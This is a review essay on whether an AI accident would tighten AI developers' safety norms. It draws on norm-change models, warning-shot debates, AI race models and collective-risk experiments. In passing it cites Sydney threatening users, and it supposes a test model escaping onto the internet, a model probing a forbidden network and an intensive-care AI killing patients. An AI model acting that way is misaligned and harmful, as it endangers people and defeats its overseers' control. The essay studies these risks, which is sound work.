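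These are good reasons to doubt that norms can change only after one decisive event. They don't show that people respond soon enough without one, because people may respond late to most dangers. In terms of thresholds, Grace's account fits a group in which someone is always nearly ready to speak next, and Yudkowsky's fits a group in which, at some point, no one is. If private worry about AI rose for years but developers' public conduct changed only after a single event, that would favour Yudkowsky's account, while a steady tightening of norms without such an event would favour Grace's.

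Latané and Darley leaned towards the explanation that people sat in the smoke because they took the others' calm as evidence that there was no danger. If that is right, developers who see their colleagues carry on as usual may become less worried, and a poll of private opinion would not show how worried they would have been alone.

### Groups that resist and then switch

Even people who agree that a new norm is better may lose out by adopting it before others do. De, Nau and Gelfand (2017), in *Understanding Norm Change*, modelled a population with an old norm worth a and a better one worth b. When two people meet, each gets the full value of their own norm if they share it, but only a fraction, 1 − c, if they don't, where c is the need for coordination. If c is 0, other people's choices don't matter, and if c is 1, people who follow different norms get nothing when they meet.

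The old norm can resist a few people switching if c is at least (b − a)/b. If the old norm is worth 1 and the new one 2, for example, the cutoff is 0.5:

| Need for coordination (c) | Payoff to the first person to switch (the old norm pays 1) | Share who must switch before the new norm spreads |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.4 | Any |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | More than 11% |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | More than 30% |

This is a problem for the view that threat makes norms stricter. That view holds that threatened groups become strict because they need to coordinate, but in this model the same need makes any existing norm harder to change. If AI developers already tolerate untested releases, a scare could make that tolerance harder to change, unless it also made the stricter norm more valuable. An accident could well do both, and the model cannot predict which effect would be larger.

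A conformist group can also change faster than others once it gets going. In the model that De, Nau and colleagues (2018) present in *Tipping Points for Norm Change in Human Cultures*, people weigh the benefits of a norm against their wish to match the majority. Let x be the share who have adopted the new norm, d its advantage over the old one, and m the weight people give to conformity. If there is a sharp line between following the norm and breaking it, the speed of change is

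x(1 − x)[(1 − m)d − m] while the new norm is in the minority, and

x(1 − x)[(1 − m)d + m] once it is in the majority.

When d is 0.7 and 20% of each group have adopted the new norm, a loose group (m = 0.1) changes about 26 times as fast as a tighter one (m = 0.4). When 60% have adopted it, the tighter group changes about 12% faster, because the pressure to conform now favours the new norm. At this value of d, a minority could not start the change if m were above about 0.41.

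If the line is blurred, the tighter group never speeds up like this. A norm that someone outside the team must check the network before a dangerous test has a fairly clear line, unlike a norm of testing "adequately". Going by the model, a sudden switch is therefore more likely for the network check.

Some experimental evidence supports tipping points. Baronchelli (2024), in *Shaping new norms for AI*, cites experiments in which a committed minority of about 25% was enough to overturn a convention, and a model in which a smaller minority was enough. But the experiments used a game about agreeing on names, and AI companies have much more at stake in how long they test their models. A larger minority might be necessary, or no minority might be enough. Unless researchers estimate the tipping point in advance, the theory is hard to refute, because if a determined group of developers failed to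 change a norm, a defender could always reply that the group was too small.

### Whether norms can keep up with AI

The physicist Andrea Baronchelli also worries that AI develops much faster than norms usually form. By the time developers agree on how to treat one kind of system, they may be building another. Baronchelli uses "norm" broadly, to include laws and organisations' rules, and considers how norms come from governments, less formal institutions, and people coordinating without anyone in charge.

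Governments can enforce their rules, but they may misjudge a new technology. Britain's Red Flag Act of 1865 limited self-propelled vehicles to 4 miles per hour on country roads and 2 in cities, and required a person to walk ahead with a red flag. The act lasted 31 years. Laws can still lead informal norms. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* notes that they sometimes did so with social distancing during the pandemic. Voluntary codes are weaker because companies are free to leave them. In May 2023, Twitter announced that it would leave the European Union's code on misinformation.

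Journals and universities can act quickly. Soon after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, *Science*, *JAMA* and the publisher Springer Nature ruled that it could not be listed as an author. But institutions tend to write rules for current technology, and to copy whichever institution acted first or has the most prestige. A poor rule from one leading AI company could spread to the others in the same way.

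When nobody is in charge, several possible norms may compete for a long time before one suddenly takes over. Baronchelli warns that there may be no early signs of this shift, and that the winning norm need not be the best one. An industry whose norms seem unaffected by an accident could therefore be close to changing them.

The journals' quick decisions count somewhat against the claim that norms can't keep up, though a ban on listing ChatGPT as an author doesn't show that researchers disapprove of the practice. The claim is also more convincing for norms about how to test a particular kind of model, which may soon be obsolete, than for a norm of admitting accidents, which applies to any model. If developers came to expect, within weeks of an incident, that they would all disclose accidents promptly, and still expected it several generations of models later, Baronchelli's worry would not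 apply to that norm.

### Tightening only the norms that bear on the danger

Proponents of selective tightening can accept that norms sometimes change quickly, because their claim is about which norms change. Enforcing a norm takes effort and can end friendships, so people have more reason to do it when they think it will prevent harm. After a test model escapes onto the internet, developers have an obvious reason to object to careless network settings, but no new reason to object to lateness. Selective tightening is also a natural explanation for why norms about hand-washing tightened more than others did during the pandemic. Zimmaro, Grilli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultural tightness and social cohesion under evolving norms*, list this among the differences that research on tightness has yet to explain.

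Which norms become stricter would then depend heavily on what people believe caused the accident. Engineers who blame a faulty network setting would become stricter about checking networks, while those who blame a rushed schedule might become stricter about racing to release models. The same incident could therefore tighten different norms at different companies, and if people were wrong about the cause, they could tighten a norm that does nothing to prevent another accident.

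Selective tightening also fits with the idea that people wait for one another. Grace suggests that people find it easier to be cautious when they can point to evidence that doesn't depend on their own judgement. After a breach, an engineer who objects to an open test network can point to the breach, while one who objects to the pace of AI development has a harder case to make and may look more foolish making it. The norms closest to the breach might tighten first simply because they have become the safest to enforce.

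A danger might also make only some people stricter. Zimmaro and colleagues simulated people whose behaviour, beliefs and wish to conform changed over time. They found that harder conditions, such as having to give up more to cooperate, could make people act more in line with widely held beliefs while splitting the population in two. In one set of simulations, about two thirds of the population cooperated almost always and a third almost never. If an accident divided AI companies like this, the industry's average strictness would describe neither group well.

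The main risk in testing selective tightening is circular reasoning, because researchers can easily decide afterward that whichever norms tightened were the relevant ones. They could avoid this by asking developers soon after an incident which practices they blame for it, then tracking how much developers tolerate those practices and unrelated ones. If developers tolerated the practices they had blamed as much as before, that would suggest that norms hold steady.

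## The view that a warning can fail, mislead or speed up a race

If people tighten only the norms they blame for an accident, its effect on norms depends largely on whether they see it as a warning and what they think it warns them about. Many writers on AI risk expect people to miss or misread such warnings. They also worry that frightened companies could speed up AI development, because each would fear what its rivals might do. Most of these writers are discussing laws and government policy, but much of their reasoning also applies to norms.

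### Why people may not recognise a warning

People can agree about what happened in an incident and still disagree about whether it was a warning. A comment on *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* quotes the pseudonymous writer Gwern, who calls a warning shot "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". Gwern was discussing Sydney, a Microsoft chatbot that threatened some of its users in 2023. One person might see such behaviour as an early sign of dangerous AI, and another as a minor bug that is easy to patch. Because nothing terrible happened, the incident alone can't settle the argument.

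Even a fatal AI accident might fail as a warning. Suppose an AI system that runs intensive-care equipment kills patients in several hospitals because it has calculated that this will reduce suffering. One hospital might blame a power cut and another a faulty software update, while a victim's family suspects murder. By the time investigators found the real cause, many people would have settled on another explanation or lost interest. Developers who had never considered that an AI system might act this way would have little reason to object to how their colleagues build AI. Campaigners who make this argument conclude that, before such an accident happens, people need some idea of what dangerous AI would look like.

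A near miss can also make people more tolerant of the practice that caused it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the *normalisation of deviance* in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle that broke apart in 1986. Hot gas was eroding the rubber seals in the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets, which the designers had not intended. But shuttles kept returning safely, so engineers and managers accepted more and more erosion. In Vaughan's account, they mostly followed the rules, but their idea of an acceptable risk changed.

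The same could happen at an AI company. A team might notice that a model had probed a network it was supposed to leave alone, find no damage, and worry less the next time. After each harmless incident, the team would accept a slightly wider range of behaviour. Researchers could look for this by asking developers to judge similar incidents as they happened. If the developers judged the fifth less harshly than the first, although it was just as dangerous, their norms would be loosening.

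### Conditions for an effective warning

Some advocates of halting the development of more powerful AI have published a list of conditions that an event would have to meet to bring about effective restraint:

| Condition | How an event could fail to meet it |
|---|---|
| It is likely to happen | Nothing goes visibly wrong until it is too late |
| It is timely | A model has already escaped for good when people find out |
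| It is visceral | The only damage is to data that few people ever see |
| It is sudden | Incidents get worse so gradually that people get used to them |
| It is unexpected | People have heard so many predictions of AI cyberattacks that a real one changes few minds |
| People attribute it to AI | Investigators can't tell whether AI helped to design a virus |
| It causes a backlash against AI development | People decide that they need better AI to defend themselves |
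| A response is available | Nobody has a well-developed proposal ready |

A pandemic that someone started with the help of AI would certainly frighten people, but it might still fail as a warning about AI. Scientists still disagree about where COVID-19 came from, and showing that a chatbot had given crucial help would be harder than tracing the origin of a virus. People might also want more AI to develop vaccines faster. If AI agents shut down a power grid, investigators could probably show AI's involvement more easily, but companies could still argue that the best defence was more capable AI.

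It is also hard for an event to surprise people enough to change their minds and still make sense to them, because they need to have thought about such events beforehand.

The list sets a high bar because it is meant for stopping companies from building superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses humans. A professional norm might need less. Developers read technical reports, so an incident could impress them without frightening the public. A company that finds its own model in another firm's network can also check its records to see how the model got there. But having a response available matters just as much for norms, because colleagues can insist that someone outside the team check the network before a test, but can't do much with a general feeling that everyone should be more careful. *Preparing for a warning shot*, a post on the EA Forum, argues that meaningful warnings now look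 more likely than early writers on AI risk assumed, and complains that almost nobody is working out how to respond to them.

### How alarm can lead to the wrong rules

Doubters accept that a disaster would frighten people, but point out that people can be frightened without knowing which rule to adopt. They compare making AI safe to setting many dials correctly, and think a disaster would turn only the dial for fear. If a good response needed ten independent choices, and a panicking group had a one in ten chance of getting each right, its chance of getting them all right would be one in ten billion. The comparison is too pessimistic for simple norms, because engineers who have just traced a breach to an open network connection are not choosing at random. It fits better when nobody knows what would have prevented the accident.

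Norms are hard to change once people expect one another to follow them, so developers could get stuck with a poor rule they adopted in a panic. Hasty rules might also burden the most careful companies most, while reckless ones ignore them or move abroad.

A commenter on *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed*, a 2022 post on the forum LessWrong, worries that laws would weaken norms. The commenter thinks that once laws cover a subject, people stop thinking about it morally and assume that whatever is legal is good. Most researchers would then treat safety as one more form to fill in to get funding. If so, a scare that leads to stricter laws could also loosen norms. This is speculation about how researchers think, and laws sometimes strengthen norms instead.

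Alarm may also speed up development. *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a hypothetical terrorist who uses AI to make a biological weapon. AI companies might respond that the real danger was AI in the wrong hands, and that they had to rush to build better AI to defend against pandemics. The Soviet launch of the Sputnik satellite in 1957 is a precedent, since it frightened Americans into spending more on science and joining a space race. Such a scare could even make norms stricter but less safe, if engineers began to look down on colleagues who delayed urgent defensive work.

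### The case for a strong reaction

*Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed* itself argues the opposite, that AI research would nearly shut down if journalists could blame a large technology company for millions of deaths. Nobody could easily blame a company for COVID-19, which people often cite as evidence that governments learn little from disasters. After the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, however, there was an industry to blame, and regulation made new American plants too expensive to build. The post says the response to an AI disaster might be as clumsy as the American response to the 11 September 2001 attacks, but it would be as forceful too.

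*Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (Soares, 2022) draws a more pessimistic lesson from the pandemic. Soares had urged people to treat it as practice for AI by trying to get governments to ban gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous to study them. This should have been much easier than restraining AI, because few people wanted the research and much of its funding was public. Yet Soares reports that these efforts achieved almost nothing. Commenters replied that governments had acted forcefully after the September 11 attacks and had dealt with the Y2K computer bug before it did much harm. A defender of Soares answered that AI is a harder problem than any of these, so governments would have to do better than they ever have.

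Both sides rely heavily on a few analogies, and the COVID-19 pandemic is a weak test of what would happen if everyone knew that AI had caused a disaster. Scientists have not established that research caused the pandemic, so the failure to ban gain-of-function research may mainly show how much it matters whether a disaster's cause is known.

People outside government could also respond to a warning. One of Soares's commenters suggested that it might lead AI companies to slow down or pay more attention to safety without any change in policy. Another had set up a prediction market on whether some prominent event would make mainstream AI researchers take the risk more seriously by 2028. The market probability was 7% at the time.

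### Why rivals may cut corners even when they see the danger

Developers might fully understand a warning and still not slow down. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so a team can get ahead by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

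A safe AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to every other team, where *e* is the teams' *enmity*. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone, so when *e* = 1, a team regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety level by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it, so it gains ε*se*/μ. But it has a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and its AI would then be less safe, which costs it ε/*n*. The gain and the cost are equal when

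s = μ/(en),

or the team takes full precautions if that figure is more than 1. The formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive give the following chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity (*e*) | Importance of capability (μ) | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
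| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

The danger is lower when the teams are less hostile, or when skill matters more than cutting corners. Having more teams usually increases it. In a later model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, summarised in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), dividing an industry among more firms also shifts its resources towards speed.

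Information about rivals' progress also increases the danger, because a team that learns a rival is close behind has more reason to cut corners. An incident such as a breach can reveal how capable a company's model is as well as how dangerous it is, and a rival might respond by speeding up.

The teams in this model already know exactly how dangerous their choices are, so they would learn nothing about the risk from a warning, but real companies may underestimate it. The model also assumes that the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) instead models a contest in which luck plays a part. In that contest, revealing rivals' capabilities can make close competitors more reckless, but competitors who learn that they are far apart may compete less. Under these assumptions, making capabilities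 public is safer than keeping them private unless a small lead almost guarantees victory.

Emery-Xu and colleagues give the example of the atomic bomb, which the United States built partly because it did not know how close Germany was to building one. Albert Einstein later wrote that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that the Germans would fail. Whether disclosing an AI incident speeds up a race may therefore depend on whether rivals had overestimated or underestimated each other's progress.

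### An illustration with two labs

A simpler example, with invented numbers, shows when a change in expectations could stop a race. Two labs compete for a prize of 10, and each chooses to be fast or careful. If they make the same choice, each has a 0.5 chance of winning. If only one is fast, it has a 0.8 chance of winning. Each fast lab also has a chance *d* of causing a disaster, independently of the other, and a disaster leaves both labs with nothing.

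| What a lab and its rival do | The lab's expected payoff | *d* = 0.2 | *d* = 0.5 | *d* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 0.5 × 10 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| The lab is fast, its rival careful | 0.8 × 10 × (1 − *d*) | 6.4 | 4 | 2.4 |
| The lab is careful, its rival fast | 0.2 × 10 × (1 − *d*) | 1.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Both are fast | 0.5 × 10 × (1 − *d*)² | 3.2 | 1.25 | 0.45 |

If its rival is careful, a lab does better by being fast when 8(1 − *d*) > 5, so when *d* is below 0.375. If its rival is fast, it does better by being fast when 5(1 − *d*)² > 2(1 − *d*), so when *d* is below 0.6. Below 0.375, then, the labs are in a prisoner's dilemma, and each races whatever the other does. Above 0.6, each is careful whatever the other does. Between these values, each lab does best by doing what it expects its rival to do.

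Norms matter most in this middle band because a change in expectations alone can change what the labs do. When *d* is 0.5, a lab that trusts its rival has no reason to race, so no penalty is needed. When *d* is 0.2, a lab that trusts its rival completely still gains 1.4 by racing, so a norm would have to impose a penalty larger than 1.4, for example by driving away staff.

The trust a lab needs in its rival also falls quickly as the danger increases. Let *q* be the probability the lab assigns to its rival being careful. When *d* is 0.4, being careful is worth 5*q* + 1.2(1 − *q*) and being fast is worth 4.8*q* + 1.8(1 − *q*), so the lab should be careful only if *q* is more than 75%. When *d* is 0.5, the threshold is only 20%.

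Suppose two labs are racing because they believe *d* is 0.2, and an accident convinces both that it is 0.5. Each may keep racing because it still expects the other to, even though the chance of disaster if both race is 75%. A public commitment could stop them if each found it even slightly credible. But if the accident convinced only one lab, that lab might become careful while the other kept racing. The accident could also make each lab think the other was reckless, which would lower *q* when a little trust would have been enough to stop the race.

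### Trust, transparency and falling behind

More realistic models, in which firms can respond to each other over time, also have a middle band of risk. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, modelled two firms that can speed up or pause at any moment while safety research advances at a steady rate. A disaster becomes possible once the more advanced firm's technology gets ahead of safety research. The firms race when the risk is low, and racing is no longer stable when it is high. In between, both racing and restraint are stable. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide their progress, because a firm that speeds up can build a bigger lead before its rival notices.

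This need not contradict the finding of Armstrong and colleagues that information is dangerous, because the information is used differently. Knowing how strong a rival is can tempt a team to cut corners, whereas seeing that a rival has stopped can reassure a firm that it is safe to stop too. A norm of disclosing incidents promptly might therefore help most if companies also disclosed what they had paused or changed.

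Some AI executives have described their position in similar terms. In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed but said a deal would be very hard to enforce. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes this exchange and models firms that can stop for good but are unsure whether their rival ever would. When trust is low, the firms race until disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, they may either stop at once or race to disaster. Faster detection can make matters worse at first, because each firm loses less by waiting for the other to stop first.

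Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, are more optimistic about the effect of alarm. In their model of two states, seeing the loss of control of AI as more harmful can turn a race into a situation where both would pause if they trusted each other, or even one where both would pause without that trust. But it can also lead the front-runner to pause while the other tries to overtake it.

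But people may not respond to risk as these models assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 online participants play a race in pairs. In each round, players chose between safe and unsafe development. Safe development moved them forward one step, while unsafe development moved them 1.5 steps and earned them more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, and the player who got further won a bonus. However, a winner who had made unsafe choices could lose everything, with a risk of up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

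Players chose unsafe development about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%. They responded more to their opponent's choices. Among players who were level in the race and had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were nearly twice as high if the opponent's last choice had been unsafe. The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker. When both players had just played safe, those further behind were more likely to switch to unsafe development, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses.

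The researchers had not planned these analyses in advance, and the risk fell only on the player who took it. In a real AI race, others would suffer too, so the results are limited evidence about how companies would treat a shared danger. They suggest, though, that developers may pay more attention to what their rivals do than to the size of the risk.

### How a threat can divide a group

Tightness-looseness theory assumes that a threatened group pulls together. Doubters point out that fear can also break up friendships and alliances, and that people worry about different dangers from AI, such as unemployment, surveillance and extinction. An accident might then reinforce what each camp already believed. If the public or politicians responded with rules that researchers thought foolish, some researchers might turn against AI safety altogether.

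If the industry were divided, norms could be stronger within each camp without being stricter overall. One camp might shun members who released a model early, while another shunned members who held one back. Division could also make a race more dangerous. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, when two teams know only their own capabilities and μ = 1, increasing enmity from 0.5 to 1 raises the chance of disaster from 56% to 67%.

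### Where the three views disagree

The three views disagree on four main points, though the answers may differ from one norm to another:

| Question | General tightening | Selective tightening | Doubts about warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does danger itself strengthen norms? | Yes, because threatened groups need to coordinate | Only if people think the norm would prevent the harm | Only if people recognise the danger, and near misses may loosen norms |
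| Does tightening spread? | Yes, even to unrelated norms | No, unrelated norms stay as they were | It may spread to useless rules, or to a norm of speed |
| Does it last? | Norms loosen slowly once the danger has passed | It lasts while people think the norm still protects them | Attention fades, though a bad rule may stick |
| Does competition override it? | Less than one might expect, because threat helps those who punish selfishness | More often for norms that are costly to follow | Often, unless rivals expect each other to hold back |

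## Does danger itself strengthen norms? Laboratory evidence

Experiments can isolate the effect of danger more easily than comparisons between nations can, because researchers can change only the size of the danger and see whether people's expectations of one another also change. Most of these experiments use a *collective-risk dilemma*, a game in which a group must jointly pay enough to avoid a probable loss, but each member gains by paying less.

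### Paying to avoid a loss

The game comes from Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008), in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes its rules. Six players each started with €40 and could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reached €120, players kept whatever they had left. If it didn't, they lost it all with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%, depending on the group.

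A player who paid a fair share of €20 would have €20 left. If nobody paid, each player could expect to keep €4 when the risk was 90%, €20 when it was 50% and €36 when it was 10%. Groups were clearly better off paying only at the highest risk, and even then only about half of them reached the target, though the others came close. At the lower risks, groups generally failed.

This shows that danger can change behaviour, but players might only have been protecting their money. To test whether norms also changed, Szekely and colleagues ran a longer version and asked players every day what they expected of each other. The 286 participants, who all lived in Spain, played online once a day for 28 days, with a day of questionnaires before and a day of punishment decisions after. Each day they joined a new anonymous group of six and received 100 points each. If the group contributed at least 300 points,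 everyone kept the rest of their points. Otherwise everyone lost them with a probability of either 0.9 or 0.6. Some players faced the high risk for 14 days and then the low risk, and others faced them in the opposite order. Because the groups changed daily, players had to form expectations about people in general, as they would with a norm among strangers.

If all six players pay 50, each keeps 50. If nobody pays, each can expect to keep 10 at the high risk and 40 at the low risk. Both outcomes are stable, as Gavrilets, Tverskoi and colleagues (2024), in *Co-evolution of behaviour and beliefs in social dilemmas*, point out. Someone who pays alone wastes the money, and someone who pays nothing when the others have each paid 50 makes the group miss its target. Everyone paying a fair share is better than nobody paying if

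p > T/(nE),

where p is the probability of loss, T the threshold, n the number of players and E what each player starts with. Here that is 300/600, or 0.5, so cooperation was worthwhile at both risks.

But the high risk makes cooperation much easier. Suppose a player thinks there is a probability q that the other five will pay 250 points in total, and that otherwise they will pay too little for another 50 to make up the difference. If the risk is p, paying 50 is worth 50q + 50(1 − p)(1 − q), and paying nothing is worth 100(1 − p). When the risk is 0.6, the player should pay only if q is above 67%. When it is 0.9, q only has to be above 11%. So even players who didn't care about each other's approval would have good reason to pay more reliably at the higher risk, and to expect others to do so.

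### What changed when the risk was higher

Norms were stronger at the higher risk, and groups did better:

| | Risk of 60% | Risk of 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Norm strength | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Average contribution | 48.0 | 52.2 |
| Groups that reached the threshold | 48% | 75% |
| Punishment of low contributors | 5.8 points | 6.7 points |
| Punishment of low contributors that players expected from others | 6.6 points | 7.5 points |

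Norms were about a quarter stronger at the higher risk, when strength is measured as the norm strength index's distance above 0.424, the score that random choices would produce. The index's three parts (consistency, accuracy and specificity) were highly correlated, at 0.81 to 0.99, so the index mostly measures how far players had converged on a single clear expectation.

The average amount that players thought others would want them to pay hardly changed with the level of risk, staying between 51 and 54 points. Danger therefore made players agree more closely on roughly the same demand. In an AI company, the equivalent would be developers who had always thought about two weeks of testing was right, and who all expected exactly two weeks after a scare. However, the game gave players little reason to demand more, since any payment beyond an average of 50 was wasted, whereas AI developers have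 no such natural stopping point.

On the last day, players could give up points to reduce another player's earnings. They did this mainly to people who had contributed less than 50, even though the game was over and they had nothing to gain. Those who had just faced the high risk punished low contributors slightly more, but the difference could easily be due to chance. They also expected others to punish more, and this difference was statistically significant, but only modestly. The risk did not affect how much they punished people who had contributed 50 or more. This is some evidence that danger makes people less tolerant of a particular failing without making them harsher in general.

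### How expectations affected what people paid

People who expect others to pay may pay more because of that expectation, or they may assume that others are like themselves. To separate these explanations, Szekely and colleagues asked players on eight of the days how much they would pay in each of four situations. The average answers were:

| | Most of the group think one should pay less than 50 | Most think one should pay at least 50 |
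|---|---|---|
| Most of the group pay less than 50 | 33.9 | 48.7 |
| Most pay at least 50 | 43.6 | 51.7 |

Players earned extra based on their answer for whichever situation turned out to be real, so they had a reason to answer carefully. When most others paid little, players contributed about 15 points more if they learned that those others thought people should pay more, even though other people's opinions had no effect on anyone's earnings. When most others thought people should pay little, players contributed about 10 points more if they learned that those others actually paid more.

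Players varied widely around these averages. About 37% paid much the same in every situation. Another 27% paid less when they expected others to pay more, because they were trying to make up the group's shortfall. If some AI developers think like this second group, hearing that rival companies test their models carefully could make them less careful. Szekely and colleagues warn that messages about what other people do can backfire in this way, and recommend also telling people what others think is right.

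Players' personal convictions also mattered. In their ordinary daily choices, the link between normative expectations and contributions shrank by more than half once the analysis included each player's own view of what one ought to contribute. Gavrilets and colleagues fitted a mathematical model to four long experiments, including this one, and found that personal norms tended to influence decisions most and material payoffs least. Bicchieri's account gives personal convictions a smaller role. But after weeks of play, players may believe that one ought to contribute 50 because they have seen others do so or have worked out that 50 is enough.

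The experiment therefore shows that risk strengthens norms and that expectations affect behaviour. It does not show how much of risk's effect on behaviour came through expectations, because players could also have responded directly to the odds.

### Testing the result again

One weakness of the design was that the players who began with the high risk took part in June 2018, while those who began with the low risk took part in September. Only 3 people dropped out or were excluded in June, compared with 20 in September. If uncooperative people were more likely to leave, the September group would have seemed to develop a stronger norm over the weeks. Szekely and colleagues found no sign that the make-up of the groups had changed, but they could not rule out every difference between the sessions.

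Vriens, Szekely and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the effects of pandemic risk on cooperation and social norms*, repeated the experiment in June 2020 with 293 new people. This time both orders ran at once, and nine people dropped out of each. Their estimates of norm strength for both years are:

| Year and order | First 14 days | Last 14 days |
|---|---|---|
| 2018, risk rises from 60% to 90% | 0.676 | 0.813 |
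| 2018, risk falls from 90% to 60% | 0.767 | 0.750 |
| 2020, risk rises from 60% to 90% | 0.730 | 0.854 |
| 2020, risk falls from 90% to 60% | 0.772 | 0.711 |

In both years, norms strengthened when the risk rose and weakened when it fell. The rises were larger than the falls, probably because players also got better at predicting one another with practice. If practice helped equally whether the risk rose or fell, averaging the sizes of the two changes removes its effect and leaves an effect of risk of about 0.08 in 2018 and 0.09 in 2020. An estimate based only on the players whose risk rose in 2018 would have been 0.14. A study comparing AI developers' norms before and after an accident would have the same problem, since an industry's norms may be strengthening anyway as it matures.

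The evidence that norms outlast the danger held up less well. In 2018, contributions rose at once when the risk went up but declined slowly when it went down. On the first day of lower risk, players used to high risk still contributed 49.3 points on average, compared with 46.7 among players who had known only low risk. The first group's contributions then fell by about a third of a point a day. This fits the simulation by Roos and colleagues, in which norms tightened quickly and loosened gradually. But in 2020, contributions dropped to 45.2 as soon as the risk fell, below the 50.0 that players who started with low risk had been contributing. Only 31% of the groups whose risk fell reached the threshold over the rest of the game, compared with 47% in 2018. Vriens and colleagues suggest that the pandemic had taught people to drop precautions once a risk recedes, but they had no data to test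 this.

Even the solid part of the result does not settle the dispute between general and selective tightening. Both views predict that the norm in the game would strengthen, because following it was the way to avert the loss. The game had no unrelated norm that could have tightened as well.

Players also never faced a danger too small to be worth preventing. Szekely and colleagues ask what would happen if the risk were below 0.5. At a risk of 0.3, for example, players in a group that contributed nothing would keep 70 points each on average, while those in a group with a firm norm of contributing 50 would keep only 50. A norm that people adopted out of fear might then do more harm than the danger. Supporters of rapid AI development often make a similar argument about safety rules, and whether it applies depends on how large the risks are.

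### Fear instead of stated odds

Players in these games read the risk as a number on a screen, and it threatened only their earnings, which averaged about €20 in 2018. News of an accident gives people no such number, but it may frighten them. The 2020 experiment indirectly tests the effect of fear, because it took place in the early months of the COVID-19 pandemic, when Spain required masks and limited access to public spaces. The game's rules and payoffs were the same as in 2018. If threat tightens norms in general, players in 2020 should have cooperated more and had stronger norms than players in 2018, even though the virus had nothing to do with the game.

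The new players contributed 50.4 points on average, compared with 49.6 in 2018, and 63% of groups reached the threshold, compared with 62%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Norm strength rose slightly but significantly, from 0.752 to 0.766. However, the new players were also younger, more often students and more likely to have taken part in experiments before (73% compared with 43%), and experienced players may be better at predicting each other. Vriens and colleagues had expected clear increases. They suggest that norms may take longer to respond, or that people tighten only the norms that matter for the threat they face.

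Other psychologists have tried to create a feeling of threat directly. According to *terror management theory*, people reminded of their own death hold more firmly to their culture's standards. Researchers call such a reminder *mortality salience*, and typically have participants think about dying before measuring how closely they follow a norm. During the 2010 football World Cup, Jonas and Fritsche found that participants who had been thinking about death were more inclined to follow their group's norm, whether that norm was optimism or pessimism about a team's chances.

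This research is now in dispute. In 2019 Klein and colleagues reported that a replication across many laboratories had failed to find a classic mortality-salience effect, and Chatard and colleagues then criticised their data analysis. *Norm vigilance in reaction to control threat* (Czepluch, Jugert and Fritsche, 2026) describes a meta-analysis of 64 studies on conformity to norms. It found a small to medium effect, which weakened after correction for publication bias.

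Czepluch and colleagues ran five studies on a related idea, expecting people who felt a loss of control to pay closer attention to their group's norms. In the first, 117 people at a German university wrote about parts of their lives where they felt either helpless or in control. They then read whether most German, Polish or Czech students considered various behaviours acceptable, such as not tipping at a restaurant, and were later tested on what they had read. Those who had written about helplessness remembered an average of 5.41 of the six German norms, compared with 5.43 for the others. This study alone is weak evidence, because the sample was small and the task was so easy that it could hardly have revealed a difference. The next three studies used other methods and found no convincing effect on accuracy either. The fifth found no convincing sign that threat distorts how people remember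 norms. The researchers called their paper a "file drawer report" because null results often go unpublished.

Even if fear makes people conform, it would not necessarily make AI developers more careful. In the World Cup experiment, participants moved towards whichever norm the researchers had shown them. After an accident, developers at a company where everyone talks about beating a rival might conform more closely to a norm of working fast.

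### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Players in the Spanish game knew that 300 points would keep them safe, but nobody knows how much testing or restraint would make advanced AI safe, or at what level of ability a model becomes dangerous. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, studied how this kind of uncertainty affects cooperation. They had climate change in mind but didn't tell their 400 participants, and they argue that the results apply to other dangerous thresholds, such as the amount of antibiotic use that makes a disease resistant.

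Students in groups of ten could each buy up to ten chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1. Every chip earned each group member €0.05. If the group bought too few chips, each member lost €15. Before buying, players proposed a group target and each pledged an amount, but the pledges weren't binding.

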